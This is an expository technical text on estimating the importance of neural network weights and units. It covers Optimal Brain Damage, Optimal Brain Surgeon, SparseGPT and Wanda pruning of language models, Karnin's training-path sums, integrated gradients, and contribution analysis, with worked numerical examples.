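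Step 3 also shows that a weight's saliency is half the squared signal it carries, (w × y)², times the curvature at the receiving unit, so it depends on the activations and the curvature as well as the weight's size. If the curvature were the same everywhere, the ranking would depend only on the weight and the activations entering it, which Sun, Liu and colleagues multiplied to prune language models.

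The shortcut is an approximation. Elsayed, Farrahi and colleagues (2024) derive both the exact and approximate versions of step 2 in *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning*. The exact version sums over every pair of receiving units, so the computation grows with the square of the layer's width. The approximate version keeps only the terms that pair a unit with itself. As *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains, the exact diagonal for one layer depends on the full Hessian for the layer above, which the shortcut replaces with a diagonal matrix at every step down.

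Optimal Brain Damage therefore omits cross terms from both the Taylor expansion, where they matter only when several weights are deleted together, and the backward pass, where omitting them can distort the saliency of even a single weight. In a network like Le Cun's, where each output has its own squashing function and squared error, the output units do not interact. The curvatures are then exact for the output layer and the layer just below it, so the omission can cause errors only in earlier layers.

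The error from ignoring the cross terms depends on how large they are. Elsayed and colleagues measured their size in a network with four hidden layers of 128 units each, trained on handwritten characters. Their index compares the overall size of the diagonal with that of the whole table of second derivatives. It is 1 if everything lies on the diagonal, and it was 0.09 for a random table of the same size. The four layers scored between 0.89 and 0.94 before training, and 0.75, 0.54, 0.81 and 0.98 afterward.

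Elsayed and colleagues conclude that the diagonal dominates both before and after training, which is fair if the comparison is a random table. But the index is a ratio of square roots of sums of squares, so a score of 0.54 means the diagonal accounts for only about 29% of the table's total squared size. Optimal Brain Damage uses the curvatures of trained networks, where the approximation is weaker than before training in three of the four layers.

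They also compared estimates with exact curvatures in a smaller network. Their own refinement of the old shortcut, which starts from exact values at the output layer, was the most accurate method, even when methods that multiply the Hessian by random vectors and average the results used 50 random draws. Random methods are common partly because of software limitations. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) notes that many deep learning frameworks offer no simple way to compute the Hessian's diagonal efficiently. Its implementation of Optimal Brain Damage used 10 random draws on each of 1,000 small batches of data, which took too much computation to repeat in full after every round of deletions.

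### Keeping the curvature positive

A computed curvature can be negative, even though the exact curvature at a true minimum cannot. For example, if a logistic unit outputs 0.1 when the target is 1, f′² is 0.0081 but the second term in step 1 is −0.065. The curvature is then −0.057, and the formula would give a negative saliency. Averaging over patterns usually offsets such cases, but not always, particularly if training has not converged or the missing cross terms matter.

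Le Cun and colleagues pointed out that one can drop the f″ terms in steps 1 and 2, which is called the Levenberg–Marquardt approximation. Only squares and products of squares remain, so the result cannot be negative. In the example it is 0.0081. However, the calculation treats each unit's response as linear near its present state and keeps only the curvature that comes from squaring the error. For the logistic unit with a weight of 2, the approximation roughly halves the saliency, from 0.041 to 0.022, moving it further from the true value of 0.118.

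Hidden rectified units are linear on each side of zero, so f″ is zero except at that point, and dropping it introduces little error. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) uses a general form of the same approximation, the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, in its modern version of Optimal Brain Damage. Its stated reason is that the full Hessian is infeasible to compute even for small networks.

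### Weights that share a value

In the digit network, one parameter could set the weight of hundreds of connections. A separate unit detects the same small pattern, such as a stroke, at each position in the image, and these units share their weights. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a first hidden layer with four groups of 576 units, where all the units in a group share one set of 26 weights, including the bias.

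Le Cun, Denker and Solla calculated the curvature for a shared parameter by adding up the curvatures of all the connections it controls. For a weight in the first hidden layer, this sum has 576 terms. The exact second derivative also includes the cross terms between every pair of those connections, making 331,776 terms in all.

Deleting a shared parameter cuts all its connections at once, so the diagonal assumption affects the estimate even for a single deletion. If one parameter controls both weights of 0.5 in the earlier example, the sum of their curvatures is 4, which gives a saliency of 0.5. The exact curvature is 8, so the true damage is 1.

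### The recipe

The procedure in *Optimal Brain Damage* has six steps:

1. Choose a reasonable network design.
2. Train the network until it reaches a reasonable solution.
3. Compute the curvature for each parameter.
4. Compute each saliency as half the curvature times the parameter squared.
5. Sort the parameters by saliency and delete some with low values.
6. Go back to step 2.

Deleting a parameter means setting it to zero and holding it there. Le Cun and colleagues mentioned, as variants, shrinking low-saliency parameters instead of zeroing them and letting deleted parameters adapt again. They gave no rule for how many parameters to delete per round or when to stop.

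Going back to step 2 retrains the network, which repairs the damage and returns the network to a minimum. The saliency estimate assumes that the slopes are zero, which is no longer true after a deletion moves the network away from its minimum. Deleting fewer parameters per round keeps the neglected cross terms small, but it means training more often.

### Deleting weights from a digit reader

The test network took a 16 by 16 pixel image of a digit as input and had one output for each of the ten digits. It had 98,442 connections and 2,578 free parameters. The images came from zip codes on real mail and from printed fonts. Le Cun, Denker and Solla give approximately 9,300 training examples and 3,350 test examples. These figures may be a mistake, because they match the totals of 9,298 handwritten and 3,349 printed digits given by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, who report 9,840 training and 2,707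 test examples.

Training on a Sun workstation took about three days for 30 passes through the data, or roughly 2.4 hours a pass. If a forward pass alone took half that time, measuring the error after removing each of the 2,578 parameters separately would have taken about four months, while computing all the saliencies should have taken a few hours.

Le Cun and colleagues deleted parameters in order of saliency and in order of size, and deletion by saliency raised the error significantly less. They also tried random deletion, which raised the error too much to plot on the same graph. Deletion by size is the more useful comparison because it requires no extra computation, so the gap between the size and saliency curves shows how much the second derivatives helped on this network.

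They then checked the estimates by plotting the actual error against the error predicted from the sum of the deleted parameters' saliencies. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, the actual error rose above the prediction.

Le Cun and colleagues gave two reasons for the split. First, the cross terms become disproportionately important as deletions accumulate. There are about 320,000 pairs among 800 deleted parameters and about 1.1 million among 1,500, so the number of neglected pairs grows much faster than the number of saliencies in the sum. Second, the procedure deletes larger parameters later, and the parabola is less accurate over longer distances. The direction of the error is consistent with the example of two weights that share a job, where each seems unimportant because the other is still there.

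The agreement over the first 800 deletions is good evidence that the predicted total is accurate, but weaker evidence about individual parameters, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel in a sum. The deleted parameters also have the lowest saliencies, and if most of them do almost nothing, the predicted and actual curves will both stay nearly flat. The graph does not test whether deleting a parameter with twice the saliency of another does twice the damage. A few years later, *Second order derivatives for network pruning* introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, which includes the cross terms that Optimal Brain Damage omits.

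Retraining allowed many more deletions than the predictions alone suggested. With retraining, training and test error stayed almost the same until about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, were deleted. This result reflects the whole procedure, not just the saliency estimates, which predict the damage with the other weights held fixed. Retraining lets those weights compensate for the deleted ones, so a parameter can have a large removal effect and still be replaceable.

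The extra deletions are more impressive because the network was already small and accurate. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues explain that they had used Optimal Brain Damage to cut it down to 2,578 parameters from about four times as many. It had an error rate of 3.4% on the test set before the extra deletions.

### Saliency charts and the choice of error measure

Le Cun, Denker and Solla made the earlier reduction by hand. They charted the saliencies of all 10,000 parameters in the previous year's digit network and looked for patterns. To their surprise, several large groups of parameters appeared expendable. They removed the entire second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters, and made other design changes based on the charts.

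The researchers used saliencies to understand the network as well as to prune it. A list of the lowest saliencies would have suggested scattered deletions, but a chart could suggest that a whole part of the design was contributing little. They still had to remove that part to check, because the saliencies of a large group of weights need not add up to the effect of removing the group.

The cut gave three different answers. The mean squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, but the network misclassified fewer test digits than before. By the training error, which is what the saliency estimates, the layer mattered a great deal. By the number of mistakes on new digits, the network was better off without it. (Cutting out a layer also means connecting its neighbors in a new way, so these figures describe a redesigned network and are not a pure removal effect.)

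Part of the difference arises because one error is measured on training examples and the other on new ones. A tenfold rise can also be small in absolute terms if the starting value is tiny. For instance, if the training error rose from 0.002 to 0.02 and the test error from 0.02 to 0.03, the ratios would match the reported ones, but the two rises would be of similar size. The layer may have been fitting details of the training digits that did not help with other digits. Saliencies computed on the training set include a weight's contribution to fitting those details. Computing them on the test set instead would not be a simple fix, because a minimum of the training error is not a minimum of the test error, so the estimate would again need the first-derivative terms.

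The rest of the difference comes from squaring the error. The network's target was +1 for the correct digit and −1 for the other nine, and its answer is the digit with the highest output. If the correct digit's output is 0.6 and the others are all −0.5, the squared errors add up to 2.41, but the answer is right. If the correct digit's output is 0.1, one wrong digit's is 0.2 and the other eight are −1, the total is lower, at 2.25, but the answer is wrong. A deletion that makes every output a little less extreme can therefore raise the squared error on every digit without causing any mistakes.

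Le Cun and colleagues concluded that mean squared error was not the best objective for this task. Their method extends easily to other measures that add up over the training examples. Most classifiers now use cross-entropy, which penalizes a network for giving the correct answer a low probability. Elsayed and colleagues give the curvature of this measure at an output with probability q as q − q². The curvature is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but 0.0099 at 0.99, so saliencies computed from it depend mostly on the examples the network is unsure about. These saliencies come closer to counting mistakes, because a small change is most likely to alter the answer on those examples. But they are poor at detecting when a deletion is large enough to overturn a confident answer.

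The formula doesn't work if E is the number of mistakes. That number stays constant under most small changes to a weight and jumps when an answer flips, so its slope and curvature are zero almost everywhere. A researcher can use a smooth measure to choose which weights to delete, but then has to delete them and count the mistakes to find out how many the deletion causes.

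## Corrections for interacting weights and for large changes

Optimal Brain Damage ignores the cross terms between weights and assumes that the error is quadratic over the whole change from a weight's current value to zero. Babak Hassibi and David Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon keeps the quadratic approximation but includes the cross terms. Karnin had already avoided the quadratic approximation in 1990 by adding up the slopes of the error while the network trained.

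A case with two weights shows how much the cross terms can matter. Suppose the network is at a minimum, each weight has a curvature of 1, and the cross term between them is 0.9. This can happen when two inputs that are nearly copies of each other feed the same output unit. If the weights change by δ₁ and δ₂, then

rise in E = ½δ₁² + ½δ₂² + 0.9 × δ₁δ₂

The diagonal method drops the last term. The table compares the rise in error it predicts for deleting both weights with the true rise, assuming the error is exactly this parabola.

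| Weights | Diagonal prediction | True rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.54 |
| 1 and −0.8 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

The diagonal method squares each weight separately, so it gives the same answer whether the two weights reinforce each other or mostly cancel.

### Letting the surviving weights adjust

*Second order derivatives for network pruning* does more than put the missing term back. Hassibi and Stork looked for the smallest possible rise in error when one weight goes to zero and all the others are free to move. In the example, deleting the first weight means setting δ₁ to −1, which leaves

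rise in E = ½ − 0.9δ₂ + ½δ₂²

The rise is 0.5 if the second weight stays fixed. It is smallest, at 0.095, when δ₂ = 0.9. This change moves the surviving weight from 0.8 to 1.7 and offsets most of the rise caused by the deletion.

With many weights, the problem is to minimize ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the list of all the changes and H is the Hessian, subject to the constraint that δ_q = −w_q for the deleted weight q. At the best adjustment, moving any surviving weight a little further cannot reduce the error. The slopes after the change, which are the entries of Hδ, must therefore be zero for every weight except q. This gives

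Hδ = −λ e_q

where e_q is a list with 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere, and λ is a number still to find (a Lagrange multiplier). Multiplying both sides by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, shows that δ is −λ times column q of H⁻¹. The constraint then requires λ to be w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq, where [H⁻¹]_qq is the diagonal entry for weight q. Putting this back gives the two formulas of Optimal Brain Surgeon:

adjustment of all weights = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × column q of H⁻¹

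saliency of weight q = w_q² / (2 × [H⁻¹]_qq)

In the example, H⁻¹ has 5.26 on the diagonal and −4.74 off the diagonal. The saliency of the first weight is 1 / (2 × 5.26), or 0.095, and the adjustment to the second weight is 4.74 / 5.26, or 0.9. Without cross terms, [H⁻¹]_qq would be 1 divided by the weight's own curvature, and the saliency would be the same as in Optimal Brain Damage.

When only one weight changes and the error is quadratic, the diagonal formula is exact, so 0.5 is the effect of removing the weight alone. Hassibi and Stork's saliency, 0.095, is the increase in error that remains after the other weights have been adjusted to compensate as well as possible, although they describe it as a more general definition of the same quantity. The lower figure is more useful for pruning a network, since the remaining weights will be adjusted anyway. It is a poor guide to what the weight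 is doing now, because two weights that can substitute for each other will both get low scores.

The adjustment also accounts for the joint effect that the diagonal sum leaves out. After the first deletion, the remaining weight is 1.7, and deleting it raises the error by ½ × 1.7², or 1.445. Adding the earlier 0.095 gives 1.54, the true rise from deleting both. If the second weight starts at −0.8, the adjustment moves it to 0.1, deleting it raises the error by 0.005, and the total rise is 0.10. Hassibi and Stork's procedure repeatedly deletes the weight with the lowest saliency, adjusts the rest, and recomputes the inverse, stopping when the lowest saliency is no longer small compared with the error.

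### Building the inverse one example at a time

Inverting a table with millions of entries looked impractical, so Hassibi and Stork built the inverse directly from the training examples. They started from the Levenberg–Marquardt approximation but kept the cross terms. For a network with one output, the table's entry for weights i and j is the product of the output's slopes with respect to w_i and w_j, averaged over the P training examples.

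Each example therefore adds one simple table to the Hessian, and a standard formula gives the effect on the inverse. If X is the list of the output's slopes on the new example, then

new H⁻¹ = old H⁻¹ − (old H⁻¹ X)(old H⁻¹ X)ᵀ / (P + Xᵀ old H⁻¹ X)

The calculation starts from a matrix with 1/α on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, where α is a constant between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, and takes a single pass through the training set.

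Two examples with slopes of (1.2, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.2) produce almost exactly the Hessian of the two-weight case. With α at 10⁻⁴, both diagonal entries of the inverse start at 10,000. After the first example they are about 2,810 and 7,191. These values are still so large that the saliencies are tiny, because with only one example, any change in one weight can be offset by a change in the other. The second example rules this out, and both entries fall to about 5.2. The constant α also mildly penalizes large changes to the weights, which helps keep the changes within the range where a parabolic approximation is plausible.

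### How much the cross terms helped

Hassibi and Stork's clearest demonstration used a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Optimal Brain Damage, Optimal Brain Surgeon and deletion by size each picked a different weight. Deleting Optimal Brain Surgeon's choice and adjusting the other eight weights as it prescribed left the error at zero. After either of the other two deletions, even retraining could not bring the error back to zero. When the network was trained from other random starting weights, the older methods sometimes picked a weight the network didn't need, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

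This is the basis of the claim that Optimal Brain Damage often deletes the wrong weight. Hassibi and Stork blamed the diagonal assumption, and reported that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they had studied. Later measurements by Elsayed and colleagues suggest that how close the Hessian is to diagonal varies considerably between layers. XOR is also an unusually strict test, because a network this small has almost no redundant weights and one bad deletion can make it fail. The diagonal method removed 60% of the parameters from Le Cun's digit-recognition network, which recovered its performance with retraining.

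The following results are for the MONK's problems, three benchmark tasks built on logical rules, without retraining. Another group had trained the starting networks with a penalty on large weights.

| Task | Weights before | Weights after | Test accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 97.2% |

Hassibi and Stork thought the trimmed networks were simple enough for someone to recover the original rules from them. They also trimmed a version of NETtalk from 5,546 weights to 2,438, retrained it, and trimmed it again to 1,560. Its test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701. The paper compares the 1,560 weights with the 18,000 in the original NETtalk, but most of that difference comes from starting with a smaller network.

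None of these larger experiments includes Optimal Brain Damage. *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, a follow-up by Hassibi, Stork and colleagues, compared the two methods on an artificial classification task with a 64-weight network. The network was retrained for 60 epochs after each deletion by Optimal Brain Damage, but not after deletions by Optimal Brain Surgeon. The training errors were about equal at first. Optimal Brain Surgeon's was then lower until it had deleted about 24 weights, when its performance deteriorated, perhaps because the parabola no longer fitted. Its test error fell steadily over the first 22 deletions, while Optimal Brain Damage's mostly rose. On a network for controlling a photocopier, cut from 65 weights to 34, the test error was 0.012 with Optimal Brain Surgeon and 0.023 with Optimal Brain Damage.

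Hassibi and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to skipping retraining, because they think retraining makes a trimmed network fit the noise in its training data again. If they are right, we cannot tell from these results how much the cross terms helped, because the two methods differed in both retraining and the use of cross terms.

The cross terms take a lot of memory and computation. Hassibi and colleagues estimated that n weights require storing about n²/2 numbers and performing about P × n² operations for every deletion. The version of NETtalk with 5,546 weights needs about 15 million stored numbers, and a language model with 7 billion weights would need more than 10¹⁹. Hassibi and colleagues also tried a shortcut that kept only five directions of the inverse, but it left 28, 27 and 11 weights on the MONK's problems, while the full method left 14, 16 and 4. (The earlier paper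 reported 15 instead of 16.)

### Inverse Hessians in language models

Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, made the method affordable for language models by changing the error. They take one layer at a time, feed it sample text, and measure how far the deletions move its outputs:

layer error = Σ (original output − new output)²

Each output of such a layer is a weighted sum of its inputs, so this error is exactly quadratic in the weights. A second-order approximation of the error is therefore exact for changes of any size, including deleting a weight.

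Using the layer error also makes the Hessian much smaller. Each output has its own row of weights, and weights in different rows do not interact. Within a row, the Hessian depends only on the products of pairs of inputs, so it is the same for every row. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, and its Hessian would ordinarily have about 280 trillion entries. With the layer error, all the rows share one Hessian of 16.8 million entries.

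Rows cannot easily share one table once deletions begin, because different rows lose different weights and each then needs its own inverse. Frantar and Alistarh process the inputs in a fixed order, from left to right. When they remove a weight, they adjust only the weights to its right in the same row, so all rows need the same inverse at each step. But weights near the end of a row have few others left to compensate for their removal. The method chooses which weights to delete for 128 inputs at a time, using Optimal Brain Surgeon's saliency.

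The method took about four hours on a single graphics processor for OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights. Deleting half of the weights this way changed perplexity on a standard text from 8.35 to 8.21, while deleting the smallest half raised it to about 43,000. The method did more harm to small models, raising perplexity from 27.66 to 36.85 in the 125-million-weight version.

These are good results for compression, but the saliency now measures only a weight's effect on its own layer's outputs. A weight can change those outputs a great deal with little effect on the model's final output, if later layers don't use the part that changed.

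Wanda, the method from Sun, Liu and colleagues that scores each weight by the product of weight and activation size, fits into the same scheme. The square of this score is exactly the rise in layer error when that weight is removed and the others stay unchanged. *Thanos* (2025), which presents another pruning method, therefore compares the relation between Wanda and SparseGPT to that between Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) adds pruning by weight size to the comparison. Pruning by weight size amounts to assuming that all inputs are equally large and uncorrelated, while Wanda accounts for their sizes and SparseGPT for both their sizes and their correlations. Gupte and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into interpretable features, still work after the model is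 pruned, and found that pruning by weight size damaged them most.

Wanda doesn't change the remaining weights and needs no inverse. Sun and colleagues report that its scores can take 1/300 as long to compute as SparseGPT's. The difference is smaller over a whole run. In *ROSE*, Su and Wang (2026) timed Wanda at 1.75 minutes and SparseGPT at 4.76 minutes on a model with 7 billion weights.

Su and Wang also showed that SparseGPT's fixed pruning order does some harm. In some layers the large weights sit close together, and if that group is pruned late, few weights remain to compensate for its losses. Their method, ROSE, estimates the losses in advance and prunes the groups with the largest losses first. Reversing this order increased the layer error. The table gives their perplexities for LLaMA-3 8B, which has a perplexity of 6.14 before pruning.

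| Weights deleted | By size | Wanda | SparseGPT | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 338,000 | 23.34 | 15.23 | 15.50 |
| 70% | 1,620,000 | 123.78 | 40.48 | 40.29 |
| 80% | 8,540,000 | 986.97 | 203.45 | 172.14 |

Adjusting the remaining weights makes a large difference here, and the order makes a modest one. But with 60% of the weights removed, even the best method more than doubles the perplexity, while Frantar and Alistarh could remove that share of OPT-175B's weights with little loss. How many weights can be removed without much loss evidently depends on the model as well as the method.

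The same formulas work when a weight moves to a value other than zero. GPTQ, a widely used method for storing weights with fewer digits, rounds weights one at a time and adjusts the later ones to compensate for the rounding error. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) proves that GPTQ, run in reverse order, gives the same results as Babai's nearest plane algorithm, a method for finding a grid point close to a given point. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) applies Optimal Brain Surgeon's adjustment to singular values, the strengths of the simple patterns that add up to a layer's table of weights. When it removes some patterns, it adjusts the strengths of the others to compensate.

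### Adding up slopes during training

A parabola still only approximates the error of a whole network, and Karnin's estimate avoids using one. *Multilayer Feed-Forward Artificial Neural Network Integrated with Sensitivity Based Connection Pruning Method* (Urolagin, Prema and colleagues, 2012) retraces the derivation, which starts from the exact effect of removing a weight. As with a unit's gate, this effect is an area under a curve of slopes. The curve gives the slope of the error as the weight moves from 0 to its final value w_f while all the other weights stay at their final values. Calculating this area after training would take new passes through the data for every weight.

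Training has already computed slopes along a different path, from each weight's random starting value w_i to w_f. Karnin used those:

estimated removal effect = −[Σ (slope × change in weight)] × w_f / (w_f − w_i)

The sum runs over all training steps and needs only one running total per weight. In plain back-propagation, each change is minus the learning rate η times the slope, so each term in the sum is minus the squared change divided by η, and this minus sign cancels the one in front of the sum. Bulín, Šmídl and Švec (2018) give this version in *Towards Network Simplification for Low-Cost Devices by Removing Synapses*. Reed and Marks point out that training with momentum, where each change also depends on earlier ones, requires the general sum.

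The last factor rescales the sum to cover a path that starts at zero. If a weight went from 0.2 to 1 during training, it covered 0.8 of the distance from zero to its final value, so the factor is 1/0.8 = 1.25. This assumes that the average slope between 0 and 0.2 is the same as between 0.2 and 1.

The logistic unit from the first section has a weight of 2 and a true removal effect of 0.118. Suppose training started at a weight of 0.1 and took small steps. Karnin's method adds up the slopes along the way to get a fall in error of 0.106, which rescaling raises to 0.111. This is closer to the true effect than the first-order estimate of 0.025 or the second-order estimate of 0.066, because training passed through the steep part of the curve.

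With a single weight, the training path and the removal path are the same line apart from the missing stretch. In a real network all the weights move at once, and the slope for one weight depends on the values of the others. Suppose the earlier pair of weights, which each end at 0.5 and together produce an output of 1, both start at zero and grow at the same rate. The squared error falls from 1 to 0, and Karnin's sum assigns 0.5 to each weight. Deleting either one alone raises the error by only 0.25, half its estimate, although the two estimates do add up to 1, the increase from deleting both. If one weight had grown before the other, this total would be split differently between them, even though the trained network would be the same.

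The rescaling can also badly distort the estimate. If a weight starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.51, its sum is multiplied by 51. If a weight shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3, the factor is −1.5, so under plain back-propagation its estimate is negative and it would be among the first removed. The formula in effect assumes that the error would have kept falling as the weight shrank to zero, but training may have stopped at 0.3 because that was the best value.

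Urolagin and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits, deleting weights with estimates below a threshold after every 1,000 epochs. With a threshold of 0.0005, the final network got 80.3% of the test digits right, compared with 77.1% for a network that kept all its weights. A threshold of 0.001 gave 76.6%. Weights with low estimates can evidently matter a good deal together. After 4,000 epochs, removing 56 weights with estimates below 0.0005 cut accuracy on the training digits from 96.8% to 88.7%, though further training restored it.

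### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, also adds up slopes along a path, but the user chooses where the path begins and it is always a straight line. The method divides a network's output F for one particular case among its inputs. It starts from a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and moves every input towards its actual value x at the same time:

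attribution to input i = (x_i − x′_i) × (average slope of F with respect to input i along the line)

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so a first-order estimate of the input's effect is also zero. Between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the function.

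They found that 20 to 300 points along the line were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Karnin's sum takes almost no extra computation, but it has to be collected while the network trains, and it depends on the path that training happened to take. Integrated gradients works on any trained network whose slopes are available, and it always gives the same attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

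The attributions add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline, so users can check whether they have sampled enough points. Attributions computed along other paths add up in the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because, among methods that use a single path, only it always gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such uniqueness proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so they strengthen the case for the straight line, but that case still depends on assumptions.

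Attributions computed along a straight line from the baseline can differ from removal effects. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and actual values of 1 and 3. The first input is smaller all along the line, so its attribution is 1 and the second input's is 0. Yet setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both removal effects are 1. The attributions can't match both effects because they must add up to 1, the total change in output. Moving the second input alone, with the first held at 1, gives the correct removal effect. The slope is 1 for the first third of the distance and 0 after that, and 3 × ⅓ = 1. But this method needs a separate path for every input, which takes more computation than removing each input and running the network again.

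## Contribution analysis: weight times activation

Most of the estimates so far use derivatives. Contribution analysis, which Sanger introduced in 1989, needs only the weights and one forward pass. It takes a single connection to an output unit and measures how strongly the sending unit pushes the output towards or away from the correct answer on one input:

contribution = weight × activation of the sending unit × sign of the target

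The sign is +1 if the output unit should be on and −1 if it should be off. For example, a hidden unit with an activation of 0.8 and a weight of 3 adds 2.4 to the output unit's total input. Its contribution is 2.4 if the output should be on and −2.4 if it should be off.

Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, summarize Sanger's argument for multiplying weight by activation, which is that a sending unit has little effect if either value is small, even when the other is large. Suppose three hidden units have weights of 5, 2 and 0.1 and activations of 0.02, 0.7 and 0.9. The first has the largest weight and the third the highest activation, but they add only 0.1 and 0.09 to the output unit's total input, while the second adds 1.4.

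In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria trained a network similar to NETtalk, with 300 hidden units, to pronounce 2,998 one-syllable words. Grouping the words by their hidden activations put "pint" with "tint" and "give" with "gibe", although the network pronounced all of them correctly. Multiplying the activations by the output weights and adding up the products separated the two sounds of the letter i. This had to work, because the sum is the output unit's total input apart from a constant, but it confirms that grouping by activations alone had missed a distinction the network was using.

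### An array of contributions for NETtalk

Each contribution involves one output unit, one hidden unit and one input pattern, so the contributions form a three-dimensional array. Sanger built this array for a small version of NETtalk. In the full version, with 26 output units and 80 hidden units, a list of 1,000 five-letter words would produce 10.4 million contributions.

To make the array readable, Sanger took two-dimensional slices and summarized each with principal components analysis. This method finds the combination of quantities, called a component, that captures the most variation in a table, then a second component that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each input pattern gets a score on each component, and each contribution gets a loading that measures how closely it follows that component.

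A slice for one output unit contains the contributions from all the hidden units on all the patterns. Hidden units with high loadings on the same component affect the output on the same patterns, so the slice shows how the network distributes responsibility for that output. A slice for one hidden unit contains its contributions to all the outputs and shows the unit's local responsibilities. An earlier analysis, *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, used only the hidden activations, whereas Sanger's slices could also connect particular hidden units to particular outputs.

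### Networks with connections that skip layers

Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks trained by cascade-correlation, which starts with no hidden units and adds them one at a time, each on its own layer. Each new unit receives connections from all the inputs and all the earlier hidden units. The inputs also connect directly to the outputs, so an analysis of hidden activations would miss the effect of these direct connections.

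Their formula covers every unit that sends a connection to an output:

c_ijk = w_jk × a_ij × 2t_ki

Here a_ij is the activation of sending unit j on pattern i, w_jk is its weight to output unit k, and t_ki is the target. The targets were 0.5 and −0.5, so doubling a target gives its sign. Shultz and Elman put all the contributions in one table, with an entry for each output weight on each pattern, and applied principal components analysis to it.

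They tried this on three kinds of task, with three networks for each version. The first was a continuous form of XOR, in which the network receives a point in a square and should turn its output on if the point is in either of two diagonally opposite quarters. Although the networks recruited different numbers of hidden units and had different loadings, two components in each network sorted the 100 training points into four clusters, one for each quarter. The hidden units made these distinctions jointly, without clearly specializing.

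The second task was to decide whether the sum or product of two numbers was greater than, less than or equal to a third number. In the networks for addition, the first component separated "greater" from "less", and the second separated equal from unequal. The hidden unit mainly helped with the second distinction. It did not need to add the numbers, because every unit already adds its inputs. In the networks for multiplication, hidden units also contributed to the main distinction between "greater" and "less", since a weighted sum cannot multiply two inputs. Networks that learned both operations also distinguished addition from multiplication problems.

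The third task was to tell apart two interlocking spirals that each wind three times around the center. The points with extreme scores on each of the first two components formed an hourglass shape covering about half of both spirals. The components reflected the symmetry of the spirals but did not separate the two, even though the networks had learned to do so.

### What the target's sign and standardizing hid

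Multiplying by the target's sign explains part of this failure. Every point (x, y) on one spiral has a mirror image (−x, −y) on the other. If the direct weight from input x to the output is 0.5, x adds 1.5 to the output's total input when x is 3 and −1.5 at the mirror point. The two points have opposite targets, so multiplying by the sign makes the contributions equal and erases the difference between the spirals.

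Shultz and Elman recognized the problem and suggested leaving out the sign, noting that a network has no information about the target while it computes its answer. Unadjusted contributions, however, do not distinguish a unit that helps from one that hinders. Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, found the unadjusted version more informative, but it still did not separate the spirals.

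Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, identified a second problem. Earlier analyses had used correlations, which rescale each weight's contributions to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a unit's activation alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, a weight of 5 gives contributions of 1 and 4, while a weight of 0.1 gives 0.02 and 0.08. After rescaling, both pairs become −1 and 1. This removes the size of the weight, which was the reason for using contributions.

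Shultz and colleagues therefore used covariances, which keep the original scale, and left out the target's sign. The table gives their results for one network on each task.

| Task | Components | Variation captured | Main distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous XOR | 3 | 96.0% | On or off, x position, y position |
| Sums and products | 4 | 88.9% | Greater or less, addition or multiplication, size of each number |
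| Two spirals | 6 | 97.9% | x position, y position, which spiral, particular regions |

Two of the six components together separated the spirals, except for 11 misplaced points on each. The other four presumably separated those 22 points, since the network classified all 194 correctly.

Covariances still measure only variation around an average, so the analysis leaves out a hidden unit with constant activity, even though removing it can have a large effect. Mozer and Smolensky used such a unit in their objection to judging units by their weights. Principal components can therefore help explain what distinctions a network makes, but they do not rank its units by how much removing them would matter.

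### Contributions and removal

The individual contributions relate more directly to removal. An output unit's total input is a weighted sum, so setting a sending unit to zero changes that sum by exactly the sending unit's unadjusted contribution, provided the other activations stay the same. They do in a network with one hidden layer, because its hidden units do not feed each other.

In a cascade-correlation network, removing an input or an early hidden unit also affects later hidden units. Suppose an input contributes 2 to the output unit through its direct connection and also feeds a hidden unit whose weight to the output is 3. If removing the input lowers the hidden unit's activation from 0.9 to 0.5, the hidden unit's contribution falls by 1.2. The total change is 3.2, but the input's direct contribution is only 2.

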